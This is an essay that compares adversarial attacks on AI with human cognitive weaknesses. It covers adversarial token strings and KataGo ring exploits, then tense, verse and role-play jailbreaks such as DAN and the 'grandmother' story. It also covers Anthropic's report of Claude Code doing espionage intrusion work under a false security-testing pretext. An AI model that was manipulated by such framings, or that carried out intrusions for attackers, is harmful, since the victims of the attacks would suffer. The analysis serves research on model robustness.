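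Rumbelow and Watkins reported in February 2023 that ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed, though some older models still misbehaved. Later that year Willison recorded GPT-4 misreading the counting champion's username as various short strings of letters. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presented an automatic way to detect under-trained tokens and applied it to many models. These tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, or about 50 to 500 tokens in a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's. A later reviewer of the original post thought the bizarre behaviour was mostly or entirely gone from current models. Under-trained tokens can remain even if that behaviour is gone, since a poorly trained token does no harm if nobody uses it and may cause only a small mistake if somebody does.

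### Meaningless strings that produce compliance

Other strings give the attacker far more control. The best-known work on them is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It used an automated search to find strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader but made a model comply when added to a request it would normally refuse. "Aligned" means that developers had trained the models to refuse harmful requests. "Universal" means that one string worked with many requests, and "transferable" means that some strings also worked on models that weren't used to find them.

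Con artists have nothing like adversarial token strings. If a fraudster added a line of random characters to a fake invoice, the clerk would probably become more suspicious. A pretext gives its target a reason to comply, and even a bad reason is one the target can understand and act on, but the string gives no reason a person could recognise. It therefore fails the test of input, and it also fails the test of technique unless "send something that works" counts as a technique.

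A plausible explanation is that the model learned to refuse from examples that nearly all look like things people write. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible strings of 20 tokens. Training covers almost none of them, so many of the rest could happen to weaken the tendency to refuse. Some strings may transfer between models for the same reason that altered pictures do, because the models share predictive patterns that people don't notice. That is an extrapolation from image classifiers, though, and text differs in at least one way. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one.

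Rumbelow and Watkins give some reason to think that strange-looking inputs aren't always arbitrary. Their post mainly describes a method for finding the input most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. They compare it to finding the picture that an image classifier scores highest as "goldfish", which is a mass of scales and fins with no complete fish in it. That picture shows what the classifier has learned to associate with goldfish. Their inputs for words were also unnatural, and one set reflected the internet's lamentable associations with "girl". So a string may look like nonsense to a person and still contain patterns that the model learned from human text.

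People can see these strings, unlike the faintest changes to pictures. This makes the strings easier to defend against, because a filter can look for text that no ordinary user would write.

Models have since become much better at handling odd-looking text. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attacks on recent Anthropic models. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that disguised the text of harmful requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A single persuasive message worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1, a later release. The study concluded that "the vulnerability is contextual, not lexical", meaning it lies in the situation a prompt describes rather than in unusual characters.

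This is only indirect evidence about meaningless strings, because a disguised request still has a meaning that the model can recover, and a string optimised against one of these models might work better. But the result fits OpenAI's account of prompt injection, in which attackers turned to social engineering as cruder methods stopped working. If that is the general trend, developers have had the most success in removing the alien-looking exploits from chatbots.

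### A Go program that loses to amateurs

Developers have had less success with Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty spaces is usually safe, because the opponent cannot fill both. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo also searches by trying out possible continuations and using the network to assess the resulting positions. When it examines about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

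In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. Each adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, a few of the adversary's hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory cancelled its points there. Human players normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so the exploit resembles a technicality more than a failure to understand the game. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

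Researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. This one doesn't depend on the scoring rules. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate drops sharply only when it is too late, often one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

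The adversary is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, and so did novices when the researchers put it on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats every human. It therefore wins through a trick, the ring strategy, rather than by being a better player. The trick works on KataGo but not on people who have never seen it before.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server (14 of 15, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*). He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

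Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but in the 26th a few parts of the network responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same parts, so they are probably related to the weakness. This locates the problem but doesn't show what the network is computing when it gets the answer wrong.

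### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after more training it could beat the repaired KataGo again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs in more depth. The first was Wu's, which by then included over a year of extra training. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The third replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suspected that this led it to judge groups by a local method that failed on large rings. So the team trained a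 new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two out of three games against professionals.

Researchers could defeat each repair by training a new adversary, which won a large share of its games. The table gives the results for ring attacks, including one from *Beyond the Board* by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work. The adversaries differ from row to row.

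| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
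| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs increased the computation needed to find a successful attack. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. However, an attacker can keep changing the attack. To a human player, the differences between the rings are subtle and don't make them much harder to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over well to the next.

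Wu explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, in the space inside them, in the groups around them and in many other ways, so there are a huge number of possible situations. Ordinary fights between groups also vary enormously, and some are hard even for professionals, but KataGo learns them well because they come up constantly when it plays itself. Rings are rare, and too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to them. An amateur who learns that a surrounded group dies can apply the rule to a ring without having seen one.

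This is a strong case for the alien view. KataGo's skill at Go doesn't show that it understands what it means for a group to be surrounded. Its judgments evidently match that concept in nearly every position that comes up in normal play, but differ greatly from it on rings. Misperception can't explain the errors, since KataGo receives the exact position of every stone.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that seems more human. One adversary won 91% of its games, at 512 positions per move, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo needed to capture one back on its next move, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade it. According to Wu, the rule almost never affects the best move, and the same arrangement of stones is harmless when it comes up in ordinary games. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised and ignored the rule. People often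 make mistakes by applying a habit that nearly always works to the rare case where it doesn't, so the cause may be broadly similar, although human players don't fall for this particular trick.

The comparison may be unfair to KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that any player of a game as complex as Go must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach. Their adversaries could train repeatedly against an opponent that never changed, which is impossible with a human professional. Perhaps professionals would also prove to have fatal positions if they played a few million games with their memories wiped in between. This seems quite likely to me for positions that are hard to read, but less likely for positions that a novice handles correctly.

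Tseng and colleagues tested networks only up to May 2024, so it isn't clear how the latest versions of KataGo would do. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo released a stronger network in April 2026.

### Flashing lights

Some inputs bypass people's judgment too. In December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of *Pokémon* in which red and blue flashes alternated about twelve times a second. Nearly 700 viewers, most of them children, went to hospital, many of them after seizures. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing at certain rates makes large numbers of cells in the visual part of the brain fire in sync, which can lead to a seizure.

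In one way, flashes that trigger seizures are the closest human match to a meaningless token string. They carry no message and act directly on the visual system, whatever the viewer believes or wants, so knowing what they are doesn't help. In 2016, someone used them as a weapon by sending a flashing image to an American journalist with epilepsy, who had a seizure.

However, the sender could use the image to injure the journalist but not to make him transfer money or reveal a source. In this respect, flashing images are more like glitch tokens, which disrupt a model without letting anyone direct it. Such images also affect only a small minority of people, whom broadcasters now protect by limiting how much a programme can flash, much as a developer might filter out strange strings before they reach a model.

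### Optical illusions

Optical illusions affect nearly everyone. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one has fins at its ends that point inwards, like arrowheads, and the other has fins that point outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both lines and knows they are equal.

The illusion's persistence resembles KataGo's failure, since more thinking doesn't remove the error in either case. But a person who has measured the lines no longer believes the illusion and wouldn't bet that either line is longer. KataGo has no equivalent of the ruler, and even a very long search often fails to correct the network's first assessment.

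An illusion can sometimes steer behaviour. Some road authorities paint lines across the road that get closer together as drivers approach a dangerous bend. The lines make drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they brake. This perceptual error produces the action the authority chose, but only because people already slow down when they feel too fast. Painted lines could not make drivers do something unrelated, such as turn around.

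### Exaggerated stimuli

The exaggerated stimuli that the biologist Niko Tinbergen studied in animals come closer to what an attacker wants. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that a thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. In other experiments, birds neglected their own eggs and tried to sit on an artificial one much too large for them. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli because they trigger a behaviour more strongly than the natural objects it evolved for.

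The cause is similar to the one that Ilyas and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. Pecking at something red, thin and moving normally works for a chick, because the only such thing in a gull's nest is the parent's bill, and chicks never faced pressure to reject a red rod. The faint textures that the classifier used were reliable in the same way, and in both cases an experimenter can present the cue without the thing it normally indicates. The mechanisms differ, since evolution shaped the chick's response and training shaped the classifier's, but the causes are more alike than in the comparisons with seizures or illusions.

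These stimuli also produce a definite action that the experimenter wants, such as a chick's peck. Cuckoos exploit the same kind of weakness in nature, when a small bird keeps feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size. But each stimulus works for only one behaviour that the animal already has. A red rod makes a gull chick peck and a giant egg makes a bird sit, but neither would trigger the other behaviour. The strings that made chatbots comply were universal, so an attacker could attach the same string to whichever request they wanted the model to fulfil.

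Sweets are often suggested as a supernormal stimulus for people, since they are sweeter than the fruit that our taste for sugar presumably evolved for. Some people would add video games, like the earlier example of a game its players wish they could stop playing. The evidence is weaker than it is for gulls, because experimenters can't raise children away from all other influences to isolate the cue. People also know what sweets are and often turn them down. Where the stimulus works, it gets people to do more of something they already enjoy. A confectioner can use sugar to sell more chocolate, but someone who wants an employee's password would have to offer the chocolate as a bribe, which is ordinary persuasion.

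## Rewording a refused request, and framing effects in people

A model that refuses a request may grant it when the user asks for the same thing in another tense, style or language. Anyone can read a reworded request, unlike a string of random tokens. Wording also affects which medical programme people prefer, how they answer surveys and how harshly they judge torture. It is less clear whether wording affects people and models for the same reason.

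### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, then sent the rewordings to eight models. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the 20 answers unsafe.

By this measure, GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, and Meta's Llama-3 8B from 0% to 27%. The attacker had 20 tries at each request, so these aren't compliance rates, but a single try worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The figures also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's 88% fell to 65%.

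Questions about the future worked less well, succeeding with 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible explanations. Developers may include more harmful requests about the future in their refusal training, or models may treat a question about the past as harmless history. Under the first explanation, the new wording gets past a learned refusal, while under the second it changes what the model takes the request to be.

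The gap was easy to close. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training on 394 past-tense questions, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. When the refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. At 2%, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, and the model refused 6% of the harmless ones.

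Researchers call the general problem mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model can understand and answer a request in phrasings that its refusal training didn't cover. It is hard to predict which phrasings the model will refuse. Earlier studies found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, so it is surprising that this training doesn't carry over to the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to represent tenses differently, though they didn't test this.

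People who know the reason for a rule can usually tell when it still applies to a reworded request. A clerk who won't tell a stranger where a customer lives will see that the rule also covers where she lived last month.

### Verse and other styles

The models in the tense experiments are now old, but changes in style have also led newer models to answer harmful requests. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the attempts produced an unsafe answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none, although each poem accounts for five percentage points of a model's score.

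In a larger test, a model turned 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% to 43.1%. The effect varied greatly between developers. The share rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's.

Small models often gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than large models from the same developer did. Claude Haiku 4.5 even gave fewer to verse than to prose. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a request phrased as metaphor means. If so, some of their apparent caution is poor comprehension and might disappear as the models improve.

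Some of the same researchers then investigated why verse works. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on 30 harmful requests in both prose and verse, adding or removing one poetic device at a time. Adding rhyme to the prose versions turned seven refusals into unsafe answers. In all seven cases, though, rhyming had replaced an alarming word with a milder one, and the researchers concluded that the missing word made the difference. When they put the explicit words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the model's behaviour changed as this explanation predicts.

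They also examined the model's attention, a record of which earlier tokens the model draws on as it writes each new one. Attention showed almost perfectly whether a prompt was verse or prose, but it predicted much less well whether the answer would be unsafe. So the model's failures don't come from mistaking a poem for something else. No single poetic device was essential, and the researchers blame many oddities that together avoid the words the model learned to refuse.

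*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to other literary and scholarly styles and tested 31 models. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of direct requests and 55.14% of restyled ones. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate, at 16.73%, while several developers' models were above 65%. But the restyled prompts also asked the model to analyze a text, so the increase can't be attributed to style alone.

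Plain rewording has much less effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in their original wording and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. No rewording was consistently more dangerous than the original. The only statistically clear increase in unsafe answers was for GPT-4o-mini on the Chinese translations, from 7.6% to 13.5%. The indirect version cut DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. Zhou and colleagues note that translation was a stronger attack in 2023, when researchers got past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time by using languages with little text online.

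| Test | Models | Requests | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, best of 20 tries (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | GPT-4o | 100 | 1% | 88% |
| Verse (Bisconti and colleagues) | 25 | 1,200 | 8.1% | 43.1% |
| Literary and scholarly styles, with an added task (Galisai and colleagues) | 31 | 7,047 prompts in all | 3.8% | 55.1% |
| Paraphrase, translation and indirect phrasing (Zhou and colleagues) | 5 | 370 | 12.4% | 7.9% to 12.5% |

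The averages in the last row hide changes on individual requests. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of all the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. Random variation doesn't explain this, because when the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, no new unsafe answers appeared. Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of a set of harmless requests that they had answered before. Plain rewording can therefore turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal, and an attacker benefits by keeping whichever version works.

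This kind of instability differs from a framing effect in psychology. *More or Less Wrong* (2025), which tests models on simple numerical comparisons, defines framing effects as shifts in a predictable direction, whereas general sensitivity to prompts just makes answers inconsistent. Putting requests in verse is closer to a framing effect, since it pushed nearly every model towards compliance.

### Lives saved and lives lost

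The classic example of a framing effect in people is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme.

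Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although it saves 200 people in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose.

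In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and replicated the effect at about half its original size. Anton Kühberger's 1998 review of earlier framing experiments also found a reliable effect, but its size depended on the design of the task.

Survey researchers had found a similar wording effect decades earlier. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of a comparable group said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry when they repeated the questions in the 1970s. Bregje Holleman pooled the later experiments and found that the asymmetry exists on average but varies a lot from question to question.

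### Euphemisms and empty reasons

Euphemism is the closest human counterpart to the swapped words in the poems. The psychologist Albert Bandura listed it among the methods of "moral disengagement", by which people do things they would normally condemn without feeling guilty. Killing civilians becomes "collateral damage". Criminals use euphemism too when they recruit people to move stolen money. Someone who would never agree to launder money may accept a job as a "payment processing agent".

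Much of the evidence for Bandura's theory is correlational. Gini and colleagues (2014) combined 27 samples of children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, but this figure covers all of Bandura's methods together and doesn't show whether disengagement or aggression came first. Walker and colleagues (2021) tested euphemism directly with 1,906 Americans, who judged the same acts more favourably when they were described in mild terms, such as "enhanced interrogation", than in harsh ones, such as "torture". A detailed description of the act shrank the effect but didn't eliminate it. People mostly regarded the mild descriptions as truthful, so a speaker who uses them risks less than a liar does.

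Ellen Langer and colleagues tested an even smaller change of wording in 1978. A researcher approached people who were about to use a library copier and asked to go first. When she had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% let her. When she said she was in a rush, 94% did. When she said it was because she had to make copies, which added no information, 93% did. Langer concluded that people were following a habit, and that anything phrased as a reason could trigger it.

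The study was small, with about 15 people in each of those groups, so the difference between no reason and an empty one came down to five people. The effect also vanished when the researcher had 20 pages to copy. In that case, 24% agreed with either no reason or an empty one, and 42% agreed with a real one. In 1985, Valerie Folkes partly replicated the study with various reasons and found that people agreed less often when the reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait. That suggests they were listening to the reason, at least some of the time.

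### The same choices put to people and models

Because wording effects are so well documented in people, researchers have given similar problems to language models. The best comparisons use the same items for both. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles, worded as gains or as losses. The wording hardly affected the choices of reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. It affected people's choices somewhat, and those of ordinary conversational models considerably more. By comparing related open models, the researchers traced the difference between the two kinds of model mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

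*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing, and the models did this more strongly. Most of the models, unlike the human participants, also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

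So models can be more biased than people, less biased, or biased in ways that people are not. Some of their errors involve details that carry no meaning. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that, for this reason, earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

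The disease problem is a poor test because it appears in many textbooks that may be in models' training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Bose gave one open model, gpt-oss-120B, both the disease problem and a version about an invented logistics failure. The model showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the psychological effect under study, and the framing effect was then larger in the invented version. This looks more like a model reproducing descriptions of human behavior from its training data than a bias of its own, although Bose tested only one pair of scenarios.

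The effect can also change direction. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which nearly always chose the certain option whatever the wording, though its stated probabilities varied. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave the risky option by 34 points in the original problem, but lowered it by about 11 points in an edited version. A person who had simply become more willing to gamble over losses would probably lean the same way in both.

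Other models show large framing effects without any hint about the experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios modelled on the disease problem. The models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses, and in four of the six models the gap was larger than the 50 points between Tversky and Kahneman's groups. The researchers also tested 198 students, who had a gap of 19 points when they read little or no extra information. But the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and those covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

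Extra information often narrowed the models' gaps. When GPT-4.1 could read four short notes about the options before choosing, its gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the notes counted against the gamble, so a smaller gap may just mean that the notes pushed the model towards the certain option under either wording.

These effects matter outside the laboratory because people ask models for advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave a different category of recommendation about a third of the time when the same probability was described as a chance of loss instead of gain. Eliminating such effects wouldn't necessarily make the advice good, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

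### A changed belief or a missed trigger

A listener who refused a request may grant it when it is reworded because the new wording changes what the listener believes about the request, for example by making it seem harmless. Or the listener's beliefs about the request may stay the same, and the new wording may fail to trigger a refusal learned from other phrasings.

In models, researchers can look for the difference directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the numbers that three small open models use to represent harmful and harmless requests. At the end of the user's request, the numbers mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

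To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals were separate, the researchers asked a model whether each of a set of harmless requests could cause harm. The answer changed from "No" to "Certainly" when they strengthened the harmfulness signal, but generally stayed "No" when they strengthened the refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families.

Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks. When the jailbreak was a meaningless string of tokens, the harmfulness signal still marked the request as harmful in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When it was a persuasive message, the figure was 42% to 75%. So the strings mostly suppress the refusal without changing the assessment of harm, while persuasion more often changes the assessment too, as it is meant to do with people.

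They didn't test requests reworded in another tense or in verse, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The experiments with rhyme suggest a missed trigger, since the refusals depended so heavily on particular words. Training on a few hundred examples fixed the problem with tense, which might mean that the refusal had been missing, although the examples could also have taught the model that such questions are harmful. The results from OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest the opposite. With o1-preview, the tense attack succeeded on 78% of requests, though the answers were often less useful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that, in the summaries of its reasoning, the model often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, then went ahead because the question was historical, a bad reason that a person might also give.

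The human cases also differ from one another. In the disease problem, people seem to have the same facts but value them differently. One experiment found no difference between the two wordings in which information people looked up, even when their choices differed. This interpretation is disputed. David Mandel argued in 2014 that some people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would be a difference in belief, and he found no framing effect when the text said "exactly". Chick and colleagues (2016) still found the effect after this correction.

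Euphemism more clearly changes what people believe. The recruit who accepts a job processing payments may not realise that the money is stolen. Walker and colleagues found that a mild name for an act had less effect when the act was described more fully. The rhyming poems also use euphemism, but Qwen3-14B answered them with unsafe instructions, so it had evidently identified the request. A recruit who understood the job would often turn it down.

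The survey answers come closer to a missed trigger. Holleman concluded that questions about forbidding and about not allowing measure the same opinion, and that people with mild views avoid "forbid" because it sounds extreme, so the word changes their answer but not their belief. But they are choosing how to express an opinion, not failing to notice that a rule applies.

Langer's account of the copying machine experiment would be the closest human match in cause, because it holds that people respond to the form of a request without considering its content. However, a familiar form would prompt people to agree, whereas an unfamiliar form fails to prompt a model to refuse. The evidence for Langer's account is also weak, and the account applied only to a trivial favour.

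The refusal failures may more closely resemble those of a new call-centre worker who has memorised a list of questions not to answer. She refuses those questions but answers them when they are reworded, because nobody has told her what the list is for. One sentence of explanation would usually fix this, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo needed hundreds of examples and then started refusing harmless requests.

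## False pretexts and role-play

An attacker can also keep the same request and change the story around it. A caller who wants the call-centre worker to answer a forbidden question might say he is writing a novel, or that he works in the company's fraud department and is testing its security. The supposed novelist asks her to treat the question as make-believe, while the fake colleague wants her to think answering it is part of her job. Attackers have used both kinds of story on chatbots.

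### Playing a character

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users on Reddit began sharing prompts that told it to play a character. The best known was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that supposedly had no restrictions. As OpenAI made ChatGPT more resistant, users wrote new versions, including one in which the character lost points for every refusal and would die when it ran out. In 2023, users got chatbots to give dangerous instructions by asking them to tell a bedtime story as a late grandmother who had worked in a factory.

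Role-play prompts may work because refusal training covered too few voices. The examples of refusal are mostly in the voice of a helpful assistant, so a prompt that assigns another character moves the model away from those examples, perhaps as verse does. Role-play may also create a conflict between two trained habits, refusing harmful requests and following instructions, since staying in character is itself an instruction. Neither explanation requires the model to be wrong about any fact.

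People rarely fall for this kind of role-play. If a stranger asked the accounts employee to play an employee with no rules and then send the money, the employee would know that pretending to send money doesn't involve sending any. The distinction between pretending and doing is harder to apply to a chatbot, because all it does in a conversation is write text. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, gives the example of a chatbot that won't explain how to make a biological weapon but might tell a story containing the same instructions, which would work just as well for someone who copied them out.

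People do make a similar mistake when giving away information. Some social media quizzes ask for the name of a first pet or the street where the player grew up. Banks ask the same questions to confirm a customer's identity, and the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that scammers can use the answers. The player treats the question as part of a game but gives a real answer. The grandmother's bedtime story uses the same technique, though the chatbot would have refused a plain request for the same information, while the player probably never thought of the pet's name as a secret.

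### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

A fictional frame can also lead people to do serious harm. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died on the way to hospital.

The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had thought they were filming a prank. By their account, men posing as makers of a hidden-camera show had recruited them weeks earlier and paid them to do much the same to strangers with harmless liquids.

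Prosecutors charged both women with murder and argued that they had known what they were doing. Their evidence included security footage of the women hurrying to the washrooms afterwards. In August 2018, the judge ruled that the case was strong enough to require the women to present a defence. Prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah in March 2019 without giving a reason. A few weeks later they accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser charge. She went free that May, and no court ever decided whether the women had believed they were taking part in a prank.

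If they did, the story worked on people as the DAN prompts worked on chatbots, but it took far more effort. The recruiters had to stage a series of pranks that really were harmless, each of which gave the women good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. The women also had no way of knowing what the liquid was.

By their own account, the women were missing a fact, whereas a chatbot telling the grandmother's story has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it inside the story. The dangerous part is in the chatbot's own answer, and it would usually identify the same content as dangerous if someone asked about it directly.

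### Claude as a security tester

DAN was a character without rules. A subtler approach gives the model a role whose rules permit the harmful act, so it can comply with the attacker and still appear to be doing the right thing.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of this. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model run commands on a computer, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

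Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude's output also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret, so the operators had to check everything.

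Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators needed a pretext. In Anthropic's longer report, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Organisations hire outsiders to break into their networks and report the weaknesses they find, a practice called penetration testing. In Anthropic's shorter summary of the campaign, the operators instead told Claude that it was an employee of a security firm, which gave the model a character to play. They may well have used both pretexts.

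Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack and decided what came next.

Only Anthropic has access to the conversations, and it has an interest in how people understand them, since a tricked model is less embarrassing than one that simply did as it was asked. Its account doesn't include the prompts, the number of times Claude refused, or technical evidence outsiders could use to check it.

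### FIN7's front companies

About ten years earlier, a criminal group called FIN7 told people the same lie. From 2015, it stole more than 20 million payment card records from American businesses, most of them restaurants, casinos and hotels. It recruited some of its skilled staff by posing as a legitimate employer.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Kolpakov* (2018), the indictment of one of FIN7's supervisors, describes a front company named Combi Security that presented itself as a penetration-testing firm based in Moscow and Haifa. It advertised for programmers and falsely told them they would be testing clients' networks. FIN7 interviewed recruits over a private chat server, paid them salaries and tracked its break-ins in ordinary project-management software, typically with a separate entry for each victim company. To a programmer who joined, it would have seemed much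 like a normal technology firm.

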